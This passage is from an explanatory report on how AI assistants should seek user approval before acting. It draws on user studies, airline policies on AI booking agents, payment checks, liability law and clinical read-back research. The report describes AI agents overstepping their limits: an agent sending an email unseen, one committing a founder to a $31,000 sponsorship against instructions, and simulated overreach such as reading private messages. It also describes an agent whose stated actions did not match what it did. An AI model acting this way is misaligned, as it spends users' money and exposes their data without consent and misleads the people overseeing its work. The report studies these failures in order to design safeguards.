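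Sentinel is closer to an enforced barrier, because it runs separately and controls Muse's access to the internet. But Meta describes Sentinel as an agent too, so it could misjudge an action. Taking away a tool is more dependable. For example, an agent with read-only access to an inbox can suggest deletions but can't carry them out, so nobody has to approve or reject them when prompted.

### What people approved in a simulated day

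Even when an assistant is forced to ask for confirmation, the user may approve the wrong thing. In an August 2026 experiment, Yan measured how often this happened among 113 people in the United States with no professional software background. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant handled email and a calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and dealt with the tasks left after the trip.

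The assistant proposed 18 actions, and the user's goals for the day required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance, allowing eight and leaving ten for the user to decide. A third group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information.

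| How the assistant got permission | People | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when prompted | Overreach blocked | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review, then user | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 54% | 120 seconds |
| User's standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 40% | 129 seconds |

Standing rules did worst in Yan's adjusted comparison, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking people to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that gap is not statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not clearly save time either, because people had to spend time setting them.

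Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving most decisions until a prompt appeared, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four kinds of action. The group faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through, which left 199 for people to decide at the prompt. They approved 133, which was 90% of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

"Ask" was a natural choice because the categories were broad. Someone who chose "never" for spending would have lost the airport ride they needed, while "allow" would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass too. But the broad categories don't fully explain the choice. Every use of private information in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing people needed, yet 23 of the 35 still chose "ask". They had no way of knowing in advance that every use would be overreach.

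It is harder to explain why this group approved two-thirds of the overreach it saw, when people who approved every action let through 40%. Those most opposed to an action may have banned it outright, so that only more willing people saw the prompt. That can't account for the whole difference, because even if every banned action counts as a refusal, 60% of the overreach ran under standing rules, compared with 40% in the group without them. Perhaps people who had just written rules assumed that anything they now saw had already passed some kind of check, but we can't test this with Yan's data.

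Some participants also approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Before the day began, they had judged examples of what the assistant might do. In 56 cases, a participant who had said "never" to an overreach action then set an "ask" rule and received a prompt about that same action. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

In the automatic review condition, the reviewing model sent all seven overreach actions to the user, but people still approved 46% of them. In everyday use, an automatic reviewer would probably miss some of these actions too, and OpenAI's *Permission modes* warns that the company's automatic review can make mistakes.

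Approving overreach isn't always an error. Yan defined overreach relative to the assigned task, so it can include extra help that a person might have welcomed. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of the people asked to approve every action agreed, as did everyone in the standing-rules group who saw the prompt. Excluding the airport call, approval falls to 32% among people asked about every action and 61% under standing rules, so the gap between the groups remains. Several of the other actions are harder to defend. Under standing rules, people approved 17 of 23 prompts to read private messages and 17 of 29 to permanently delete an old work timesheet.

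Across all three groups, people approved 371 of the 745 overreach actions they saw. If the couple in case C caught mistakes at the rate these people rejected overreach, c would be about 0.5 instead of 0.7, and the question about the $1,200 ticket would be worth $18. The comparison is loose. The couple could catch more, because people may approve a lounge pass they like, but nobody who notices a wrong date wants to keep it. They could also catch fewer, because Yan's prompts described each extra action plainly, while a wrong date looks like any other date until someone compares it with the plan.

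People can also refuse something they need. Those asked to approve every action blocked about 6% of the required ones, and p × c × L doesn't account for these mistakes. If refusing a correct ticket meant paying $100 more for another, asking would be worth almost $6 less than the original $25.

The experiment lasted about 11 minutes, used a script and put nobody's money or data at risk. People might check a prompt more carefully when it would spend their own $1,200, or less carefully after a month of prompts. The groups were small, and Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone, although the result was similar without them. The four categories may have been too coarse, and fewer people might have chosen "ask" if they could have limited rules by amount or recipient.

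Standing rules also depend on software that recognises which rule applies. Yan set those matches by hand for the experiment and separately tested a language model that classified tools from their descriptions. The model would have failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should block, and would have stopped 4% of those it should let through.

Participants reported feeling in control in all three groups. A user's confidence in a permission setting is therefore weak evidence that the setting works.

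### Students who wished the agent had asked

People may want an assistant to ask first even if they would probably say yes. Pochampally and colleagues observed this among 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech, who used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks with invented documents and a test email account. All had used chatbots, but few had much experience with agents. After each task, they rated it on several scales from 1 to 5.

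| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write an email to a professor and send it | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student. All 20 students objected, although most considered the text adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that users regret an action they would not have authorised, even if the agent did it competently.

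The students had told the agent to send the email. One acknowledged this but argued that "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person had reviewed them. That student didn't think asking for an email to be sent meant approving text nobody had seen. The daughter in case A gives the same sort of instruction when she asks the assistant to get her father to hospital, but she would probably regret a delay more than not seeing a preview.

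Smaller surprises also caused regret. Eight students were taken aback when the agent saved a schedule as a file without telling them. They could easily delete the file, so mentioning it in the agent's reply would have been enough, without interrupting them to ask for approval.

The email and the assignment check suggest that high stakes alone don't make people want the agent to ask first. Choosing the wrong file could have hurt a student's grade, but the agent only made a recommendation, which the student could check before submitting. The email, by contrast, had already reached someone else. Pochampally and colleagues say the two tasks differed in several ways, so they can't tell whether irreversibility, the outside recipient or something else made the difference. The email also had the lowest success rating, so disappointment with the text may explain part of the low trust.

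The sample is also narrow, and nobody in the study used the prompts for long. Asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 of the 20 students chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. Yan's results suggest that such prompts might disappoint them. One overreach action in that experiment was a public post saying that the user was travelling, which is as visible to outsiders as an email. People under standing rules approved it in 15 of 31 prompts.

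### When approval becomes a habit

A developer could respond to the students by making the assistant ask about everything, but users dislike that too. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, said in October that the company had been criticised because Dots' cautious initial settings made them ask for permission constantly. According to Infobae's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), he promised to adjust the settings and said OpenAI needed to build much finer controls. By December the company was advertising that Dots asked less often for permission users had already given.

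Meta's executives told Axios that asking for approval less often could be safer, because people who have to approve every small action may start to approve by reflex. Researchers call this problem approval fatigue. Partnership on AI similarly warns that monitoring systems can overwhelm users if developers calibrate them poorly.

People can get into the habit of approving purchases without reading them in the same way they come to trust an assistant's "done" messages. If 97 of every 100 purchases are correct, someone who approves them all unread will be wrong only three times.

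A needless question therefore does more harm than the few seconds it wastes. Suppose each trivial prompt makes the couple in case C one percentage point less likely to notice a wrong date on the $1,200 ticket. Each prompt then adds 0.03 × 0.01 × $1,200, or 36 cents, to their expected loss. After 20 trivial prompts, the one question that matters is worth $18 instead of $25.

In Yan's experiment, the people who saw the most prompts blocked the most overreach, so more questions did not lead to careless approval within a single session. But they made all 18 decisions in little more than two minutes, which is probably too short for a habit to develop. An assistant that asks 18 questions a day would ask more than 6,000 in a year, and no experiment here has followed users for nearly that long.

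Narrower rules could reduce the number of questions without removing the important ones. Yan suggests that an assistant could notice when a user keeps approving messages to the same person and offer to stop asking about that person, while still asking about anyone new. In case B, such a rule might cover emails to the user's doctor but not to a consulate address the assistant has just found. Before a user chooses "ask", the interface could also show roughly how many prompts that choice would produce and what they would look like.

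Pochampally and colleagues expect some users to give up on very detailed settings and choose something much too loose or much too strict, so a product's default settings matter a great deal.

For reversible actions, Yan also suggests a short countdown, after which the assistant goes ahead unless the user cancels. That would suit a hotel room with free cancellation but not a non-refundable ticket, because a couple who were asleep would buy it by not answering.

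## What do airlines, payment firms and the law demand of a purchase made by an assistant?

Even if the couple in case C read and approve every detail of a purchase, the seller can still refuse it because software is placing the order. Colhoun reports in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* that on 11 November 2026 United Airlines became the first major US airline to bar outside AI assistants from booking its flights.

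Any AI agent that searches, books or buys on United's website or app now needs the airline's written permission, as Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* explains. The rule applies even if a person supervises the agent or approves each step. It also covers assistants that book through travel agencies, and the agencies need United's permission to use their own AI tools. By mid-November United had not authorised any outside agents.

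Travellers may still plan a trip with AI if the tool stays off United's site and app. Small (2026), in *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights*, reports that assistants such as Muse and Dots can still browse United's site to compare fares, but Search Engine Journal describes the terms as forbidding that too.

### United's reasons

United warned that customers who share their passwords with an assistant may expose personal information, and that the assistant may make unintended purchases, change the account or spend air miles without the customer meaning it to. *United Airlines Moves To Ban Use Of AI Agents In Booking Flights* (Burg, 2026) gives an example of an unintended purchase. Sebastian Heyneman, a start-up founder, asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. By his account, the agent went against his instructions and agreed to pay about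 $31,000, which he didn't have, for a corporate sponsorship.

United also pointed to declarations that only a passenger can make. According to the statement O'Connell quotes in *United is the first airline to ban bookings from Meta's AI agent*, a person has to acknowledge at check-in that their bags contain no banned items such as explosives. An assistant that ticks that box hasn't seen what is in the bags. Visa forms that ask about criminal convictions raise the same problem, because an assistant could easily tick "no" just because most people do.

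This is a good reason to keep assistants away from check-in, but check-in comes after the purchase, so United could let an assistant buy the ticket and leave the declaration to the passenger. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* notes that the airline did not claim federal authorities had banned AI-assisted booking. The warning about passwords doesn't fully explain the ban either, because the ban also covers travel agencies, where an assistant may not need a United password.

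The commercial motive better explains the breadth of United's ban on AI agents booking flights. The day before the announcement, United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said, "I don't want to create another middleman". Airline analyst Henry Harteveldt said in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* that flight searches cost airlines money and that United would want to avoid paying for a surge of bot searches. Airlines also worry that AI intermediaries will eventually ask to be paid, JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking*.

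Boris Kreiman, whose company builds AI agents, told O'Connell that the security concerns were legitimate but that the ban also conveniently protects United's direct sales. He would prefer official access for verified assistants, with spending limits and customers tapping to approve each purchase. Otherwise, he argued, people may paste their passwords into less trustworthy services.

### What other airlines allow

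United's main competitors have not followed it so far. The table shows their positions in November 2026, mostly as Travel Noire reports them.

| Airline | What it allows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| United | No searches on its site or app, and no bookings | Written permission can lift the ban |
| Southwest | ChatGPT users can search and compare flights | The customer completes the purchase on Southwest's site |
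| Delta | Assistants can complete certain bookings | The assistant must authenticate itself, and the customer is responsible for what it buys |
| American | Some AI tools can help with ticket purchases | American monitors automated traffic and may block it |

Southwest's arrangement lets the traveller check the date and price on the airline's own page before buying, but the assistant can't complete the booking while the traveller is asleep.

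Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, called his airline's approach to AI agents "more nuanced" than a black-and-white rule, according to Asianet Newsable's *DAL Stock Heads For Red Week*. He said Delta can recognise agents when they visit and will answer their questions about fares. But he also said Delta knows who a customer is, not who her agent is, and would allow only what it knows she wants, such as checking in for a flight (Shaikh, in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*). It isn't clear from this whether her agent could check in for her, a step that United considers a possible breach of federal rules.

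Other industries are divided too. The Indian Express reports that Amazon has blocked Muse while Walmart has partnered with it. PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own* reports that JPMorgan Chase barred outside agents from customers' accounts a month before United's ban.

US courts have begun to consider whether a customer's permission is enough for an assistant to use the customer's account. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop in customers' Amazon accounts. The judge found that Comet had the customers' permission but probably not the authorisation it needed from Amazon. An appeals court soon put the order on hold, so the question remains largely unsettled, but the ruling shows that giving an assistant a password may not give it the right to use the account.

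### A refusal halfway through the trip

Suppose the best flight from Chicago to London in case C is on United. If the assistant finds out that it can't buy this ticket before it has bought anything else, the couple lose very little, because they can buy the ticket themselves or choose another airline.

A refusal does more harm at the last checkout. If the assistant buys the London ticket last, which is the safest order for three non-refundable tickets, it will have spent $1,100 on the other two before United can refuse the purchase. The seats to London may still be available, but the couple have to learn of the problem and buy them before someone else does. If the assistant kept trying to get past the block, it would use up that time.

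The worst outcome is a booking that United accepts and later cancels. Under its contract with passengers, United now treats tickets that AI agents made or changed as improper and will cancel them without notice, Search Engine Journal reports. The couple might learn of the cancellation at the airport, with their flights to Istanbul and Delhi still booked and no way to reach them. The contract also prohibits hidden-city ticketing, in which a passenger saves money by booking a connecting flight and getting off at the connection. United reserves the right to impose penalties for prohibited bookings, including the loss of air miles, according to news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung*. United has not explained how it will detect agents, so the likelihood of a later cancellation is unknown.

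An assistant can predict a refusal under a published policy, unlike a sold-out flight, so it should read each seller's rules before the first payment. It should leave the United ticket to the couple, who should buy it before the assistant pays for the others. If they buy directly from United, the US 24-hour rule may also protect them while the assistant books the rest.

An assistant doesn't necessarily buy directly from an airline. Colhoun cites research by the firm Propellic, which found that Muse and another personal agent, Instinct, could take a booking through to checkout, often using an intermediary called Duffel. The consultancy Bain found that language models frequently sent users to online travel agencies instead of full-service airlines. A booking made through an intermediary or agency would fall outside the 24-hour rule, but United's ban would still apply.

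### Matching a payment to an approval

An airline that accepts assistants still has to know that the customer wanted the purchase. The Paypers reports that in November 2026 Mastercard, the travel technology company Travelport and two smaller firms demonstrated one way to show this, using a real ticket on a major international airline.

The agent, made by Booked AI, obtained a live offer from the airline through Travelport. It showed the customer the flight and the fare, and the customer approved both in the chat. Mastercard's system then linked that approval to the transaction so that the payment could be compared with it.

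The agent paid with a token, which is a substitute for the card number. The real number stayed in a secure store run by another company, Basis Theory, and the agent never received it. A leak from the agent's memory or logs would therefore not have exposed the card number.

The payment could then be compared with what the customer had approved. It would have failed if the details had not matched, for example because the agent had switched to a more expensive flight. Once the payment succeeded, the airline and Travelport issued the ticket through their usual systems. The airline took the payment directly, without an intermediary's checkout, which addresses part of Kirby's complaint about middlemen.

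Any further purchase would have needed a new approval. This could help prevent agents from paying twice after a timeout, because a second charge for the same seats should fail unless the customer agrees to it. The demonstration didn't include a timeout, though, so this is a guess.

Muse can use a simpler protection, paying with single-use virtual cards from the payment company Stripe, according to an industry executive quoted by PhocusWire. The card number is of little use to a thief after the purchase, but the card alone can't prevent the assistant from buying a ticket for the wrong day.

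Mastercard's check compares a purchase with what the customer approved, so it can't tell whether the purchase suits the trip the customer had in mind. If a couple approve a flight that leaves London before they land there, the payment goes through because the flight and fare match the approval exactly. People often approve things without much thought, so their approval may not catch the mistake either.

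Flights that can't all be taken are harder to notice when each payment is approved separately. If three sellers each sell one ticket, each of the three payments could pass its own test despite the conflict. To catch it, the approval would have to cover the whole itinerary, and software would have to compare the three tickets before the first charge.

A payment check also can't stop an assistant from making promises. Heyneman's agent committed him to a sponsorship and left him with a bill. If it did so by email, a card network could not have intervened until someone tried to charge the card.

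For now this is a demonstration. Travelport did not specify when the method would be available commercially, Colhoun reports.

### When the airline's own assistant is wrong

If a mistake gets through all this, somebody has to pay for it, and much depends on whose assistant made it.

The best-known ruling on an airline's own software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel.

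Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the website. Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and an American passenger might find the same argument harder to use. The tribunal relied on negligent misrepresentation, which means giving someone careless advice that costs them money. In the United States, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 blocks many state-law claims about airlines' prices and services, although passengers can still sue an airline for breaking its own promises. The customer whose flight home Delta's assistant cancelled would probably do better to argue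 that Delta broke its contract.

### When the user's assistant is wrong

A couple who use their own assistant have a weaker case against the airline, because the airline carried out the order it received. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did or the terms it accepted. The Act's official commentary treats such software as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

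Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act (2000), a court can't reject a contract merely because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. That condition leaves some room for dispute. If the couple asked for 4 March and the assistant bought 3 April, they could argue that the purchase wasn't theirs, but they had given the assistant the task and the card, and the airline never saw their instruction. Their argument would be stronger if they had asked the assistant only to search.

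Shem Malmquist, an aviation safety expert, told Burg that airlines fear arguments in which a passenger can plausibly deny having authorised something an agent did or said during a booking, leaving it unclear who agreed to what. Delta deals with this by making the customer responsible in advance.

The uniform Act lets people escape some mistaken orders, but the rule fits the couple's case badly. It applies when an individual makes an error while dealing with someone else's software and that software gives no chance to prevent or correct it. The couple's own assistant made the error, and airline websites usually show the order for review before payment. Ordinary contract law can also release a buyer if the seller had reason to know of the mistake. An airline might notice two seats for the same passenger on the same flight, but it can't tell a ticket for the wrong day from a correct one.

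Disputing the charge with the card company may not work either. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but a charge isn't unauthorised if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Saving a card for an assistant looks a lot like giving it that authority. Congress wrote the rule with people in mind, so a court might still decide that an assistant had no authority to exceed an explicit spending limit. No US court seems to have decided such a case yet.

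The couple could seek compensation from the company that makes the assistant, but its terms of use are likely to limit the amount. OpenAI's consumer terms have for years capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone who pays $20 a month, the cap is at most $240, a fifth of the $1,200 fare to London.

Under a California law in force since January 2026, developers and users of an AI system who are sued over harm from it can't defend themselves by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The couple therefore couldn't use that defence against an airline. The law leaves other defences in place and doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation.

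The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not money wasted on a ticket. It could matter more to a patient in Europe whose condition worsened because a defective assistant never made an emergency call.

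## What confirmation steps would each of the three tasks need?

Any compensation would come after the damage, so the couple would rather catch the wrong date before anyone pays. Pilots and hospital staff have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they often act on information they have only heard, from someone they can't see. Pilots use read-back, repeating an instruction so the controller can correct any mistake. Hospitals use structured handover, in which a doctor going off duty covers the same topics in the same order for every patient.

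### Read-back in laboratories and control towers

Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, tested read-back at three health care organisations. Laboratory staff who phoned through critical results asked the recipient to repeat them. This caught 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%) and added an average of 12.8 seconds per call. That is about six minutes of phone time per error caught, which is a small amount of time if a misheard number could lead to the wrong treatment.

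Repeating information may also help people remember it. Boyd, Cumin and colleagues (2014), in *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises*, filmed 88 simulated emergencies in which staff called in an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the patient. Anaesthetists were about eight times as likely to know information they had read back as information they had not responded to. But the researchers only observed these responses, so the anaesthetists may have read back mainly what they were already paying attention to.

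The sender also has to listen to the read-back. In a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, researchers analysed 48 hours of recordings from ten control towers. Pilots made mistakes in fewer than 1% of their read-backs, but controllers missed 7 of the 19 mistakes. The most common mistake was confusing left and right runways with the same number.

Longer messages lead to more errors. The same study cites data on flights between airports, where messages with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of messages but led to 26% of read-back errors. The effect was weaker in control towers, where misunderstandings stayed below 1% for messages with up to five pieces of information and rose to 1.4% at six.

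### Structured handover in hospitals

The best-studied handoff format is I-PASS. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the doctor coming on duty sums up what the doctor going off duty has told them.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compared nine hospitals before and after they introduced the I-PASS handover format for junior doctors. Over 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4. The rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed, so healthier patients probably don't explain the improvement. But the hospitals also ran training and gave doctors feedback, so the format may not explain all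 of it either.

Randomised trials have been less encouraging. Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues (2020), in *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events*, introduced I-PASS at randomly chosen times in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. The share of handovers in which the receiver summed up the information rose from 1.3% to 87.6%, but preventable harm was 60.4 events per 1,000 patient-days both with and without I-PASS. Each patient's handover also took 1.33 minutes longer. The trial was too small to show whether I-PASS affects preventable harm, since its results are consistent with anything from about a quarter less harm to a third more. Parent, LaGrone and Albirair (2018), in *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness*, tested a standard handover format in eight intensive care units. Clinicians felt better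 prepared, but patients' outcomes did not improve.

A larger study, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2023), found 47% fewer harmful events related to handovers across 32 hospitals, but it relied on reports from the doctors using the new format. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, which reviews most of this research, concludes with moderate certainty that I-PASS probably helps patients. Nearly all the evidence comes from handovers between doctors in teaching hospitals.

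### What carries over to software

An assistant's read-back has to come from the form or booking record, not from the model's description of it, because a language model can repeat an address correctly and still type a different one into a form. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), eight people each supervised agents on five tasks, and the most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In one travel task, the list read "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

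People also missed errors in 5 of the 40 trials. In three of those, they noticed something was wrong in a cooking game but overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

The paper also calculates when a user should check an agent's work. Each check takes time, but if the user skips one, they may have to search more steps for the first mistake, and the agent may have to redo more of them. In an example with five steps, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two right, then 90%, 85% and 85% for the rest. The method places checks after the second and third steps, then lets the last two run together. The method assumes that the agent can redo a step, but buying a non-refundable ticket can't be undone. That purchase needs a check immediately before it, even if the assistant is usually reliable.

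No single check will catch everything, and Partnership on AI recommends layers of controls before an action, during it and across the whole series of steps.

A handover from an assistant also differs from one between doctors because the person taking over may have no training and may be on a bus. I-PASS still offers a useful list of what that person needs to know: how urgent the problem is, who it concerns, what the assistant has and hasn't done, and what to do if the next step fails.

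### When nobody answers

Agent designers usually treat silence as a reason to wait. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises them to state on the approval screen that the agent will pause if the user doesn't respond. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes three options: refuse after a time limit, wait indefinitely, or wait and send one reminder. It sets the rule that software should never answer for the person. In the test environment of *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), requests sent while the simulated user is asleep get no decision.

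Whether waiting is the right default depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let r be the probability that the user would refuse an action, A the harm from acting against their wishes, and W the harm from waiting when they would have agreed. If nobody answers, the assistant should act when (1 − r)W is greater than rA.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the couple would refuse a $1,200 non-refundable ticket, and waiting until morning costs $30 on average. Buying now has an expected cost of $120 (10% of $1,200) and waiting has one of $27 (90% of $30), so the assistant should wait. In case A, the father could die if the assistant waits, whereas a mistaken call would lead to a needless ambulance trip, so the assistant should call even if the daughter might well have said no.

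The assistant needs to know what silence means before it asks, because it can't ask about that later.

| Decision | If nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Call emergency services (case A) | Call, and keep trying to reach the daughter |
| Upload the only signed version to the named application (case B) | Upload it |
| Send the file to a new recipient or through an open link (case B) | Don't send it |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket (case C) | Don't buy it, but use any free hold |
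| Cancel refundable tickets when the trip has fallen through (case C) | Cancel before the refund window closes, if the couple agreed to this in advance |

The assistant can often do useful work while it waits for an answer. The agents modelled in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer and withdraw the question if they find the answer themselves.

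Another risk is that the couple may wake up and tap "Allow" after the assistant has moved on to asking about a different flight. To prevent this answer from approving the wrong flight, the software can give every request its own number and reject answers to requests that are no longer open. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) also describes a system that saves the complete action when it asks and resumes with the same details after approval, so that the agent can't change the flight without the couple knowing. The fare can still change overnight, so the assistant has to check it again before paying.

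The three procedures below are proposals based on this evidence. Nobody has tested any of them as a whole, and the times are rough estimates unless a study measured them.

### Case A: getting the father to hospital

The daughter can do the slowest part long before anyone is ill, by saving her father's address, the ten-digit number for his local dispatch centre, and the phone number of a neighbour with a key. This takes about 10 minutes, and she has to update the details if he moves.

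When she writes that her father is short of breath, the assistant should immediately show a button that dials the saved number and tell her that anyone with him should call 911 from there. It shouldn't judge how urgent this is or which vehicle he needs. A person should make the call if possible, but if she hasn't pressed the button within 10 seconds, the assistant should call without asking for approval. If it has no tool for emergency calls, it has to say so in its first message.

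At the rate Larsen and colleagues estimated for cardiac arrest, a 10-second wait would reduce the chance of survival by about one percentage point. That wait seems reasonable because the daughter can deal with the dispatcher's questions from the start, but a shorter one might be better.

The assistant may also ring the neighbour and tell the dispatcher the father's address and symptoms without asking. It should ask before doing anything that can wait, such as booking his journey home. This procedure should start only when a person reports a symptom on a short list, such as trouble breathing or chest pain. If the father doesn't answer his phone but no one has reported such a symptom, the neighbour can check on him first.

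While the phone is ringing, the assistant asks the daughter whether her father is at home today. When someone answers, the assistant gives the address in a separate message, because long messages lead to more mistakes, and asks the call-taker to repeat it. A program can compare the repeated address with the saved one. It won't get distracted as a busy controller might, but speech recognition could still turn "fifteen" into "fifty".

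The assistant can tell whether the call connected only from the phone's call status and a voice on the line. If nobody has answered after 20 seconds, it sounds an alarm on the daughter's phone until she responds. Meanwhile, it stays on the line if the call is still ringing and redials if the call has dropped. The message to her could follow I-PASS: "Urgent: your father is short of breath at 15 Elm Street. I rang the dispatch centre at 14:02, but nobody has answered. Tap here to call. If that fails, ring Mr Ortiz next door, who has a key."

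Once the call connects, the assistant adds the daughter to it if she is available. The dispatcher takes over the medical decisions, but the assistant stays reachable. It asks whether a crew is on its way, and later asks the father or the neighbour whether the crew has arrived. If no crew has arrived by the time the dispatcher gave, the assistant calls again.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Time |
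|---|---|---|
| Save the address and phone numbers in advance | A call to the wrong centre | 10 minutes, before any emergency |
| Let a person dial, then call automatically | An approval prompt that nobody sees | Up to 10 seconds |
| Ask where he is today | A crew sent to an old address | None, if the daughter answers while the phone rings |
| Have the call-taker repeat the address | A misheard street or number | About 13 seconds |
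| Sound an alarm if nobody answers | A call that silently fails | Up to 20 seconds |
| Ask about the crew and its arrival | A completed call but no ambulance | About 15 seconds per question |

No study seems to have tested any of these steps with an AI assistant. The 13-second figure comes from laboratory calls, and an emergency call may take longer if the caller is frightened or the line is poor. Only the 10-second wait has to come before the call, and most of the other steps happen after someone has answered.

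### Case B: delivering the medical file

If the user makes the request at 16:00, the assistant should ask its one important question immediately, while the user is probably still looking at the phone. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that a request to the user name the specific action and its key details, so "Is this the right file?" would be too vague. The assistant could show the signature page and ask whether to send the 40-page version signed on Wednesday to this year's application at the consulate. It could also ask whether it may compress the file if the portal rejects it. Answering might take 30 seconds.

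The assistant can download the file, read the portal's requirements and convert a copy with an ordinary PDF program without asking. It may also upload that copy to the application the user confirmed. It has to ask before it removes a page, emails the file or creates a link to it, because these actions change what the consulate receives or who can read the file. If the portal requires a legal declaration, the user has to make it.

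The assistant should then compare the converted copy with the original. It can extract the text of both files with the same program, list the differences mechanically and have a model examine only those. This is safer than asking a model to read one as a Word file and the other as a PDF. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) tested four systems that use language models to process documents, and found that changing only the format of the same content could reverse their decisions. For a scan, the assistant has to compare the pages as images.

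Keeping other versions out of the model's context probably also helps. Laban and colleagues found that models damaged documents more when unrelated files were present. They tested editing rather than comparing, so the same effect is likely here but not certain.

After the upload, the assistant reloads the application, saves the receipt and downloads the file from the portal. The file's checksum should match that of the uploaded copy. If the portal rewrites incoming files, the assistant compares the contents again instead. The new status may take a few minutes to appear, so the assistant shouldn't resend the file too soon.

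| Step | Failure it addresses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the version and recipient once | An unsigned draft, or the wrong application | 30 seconds |
| Compare the contents after conversion | A changed dose or an unreadable page | 1 to 3 minutes |
| Open the file from the application and save the receipt | An upload without a submission | 2 to 5 minutes |
| Keep the original | The loss of the only signed copy | None |
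| Hand over any unsolved problem at 16:30 | A deadline that passes unnoticed | None, if the work is finished by then |

If the user doesn't answer and the chat holds only one signed version, the original request already covers sending it to the matching application. If there are two signed versions, the assistant should call the user first, then upload the more recent one shortly before the deadline if the portal allows replacements. At worst, the consulate would receive an older version from someone it already deals with, and the user could correct it the next day. This reasoning doesn't justify sending the document to a guessed email address, however many questions the user leaves unanswered.

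At 16:30 the assistant hands anything it hasn't solved to the user, along with the prepared file, a link to the open application, the portal's error message and the consulate's phone number. The user then has half an hour to finish the job.

Researchers have tested parts of this work with AI, including document edits and the effect of format, but they have not shown that the whole procedure gets more files to a consulate on time. Confirming the recipient once and checking the receipt work on the same principle as read-back, except that a portal has no person to notice when something sounds wrong.

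### Case C: booking the trip

In case C, the couple are the senders and the assistant is the receiver, so its summary of the trip is a read-back. The summary should cover the whole journey, and the couple should see it before the first irreversible purchase. Mittal and colleagues suggest a "dry run" for consequential tasks, in which the user can preview the work from beginning to end and change it. The assistant could take each booking as far as the payment page, where the seller allows it, so that the couple see the real prices and baggage fees instead of estimates from a search page.

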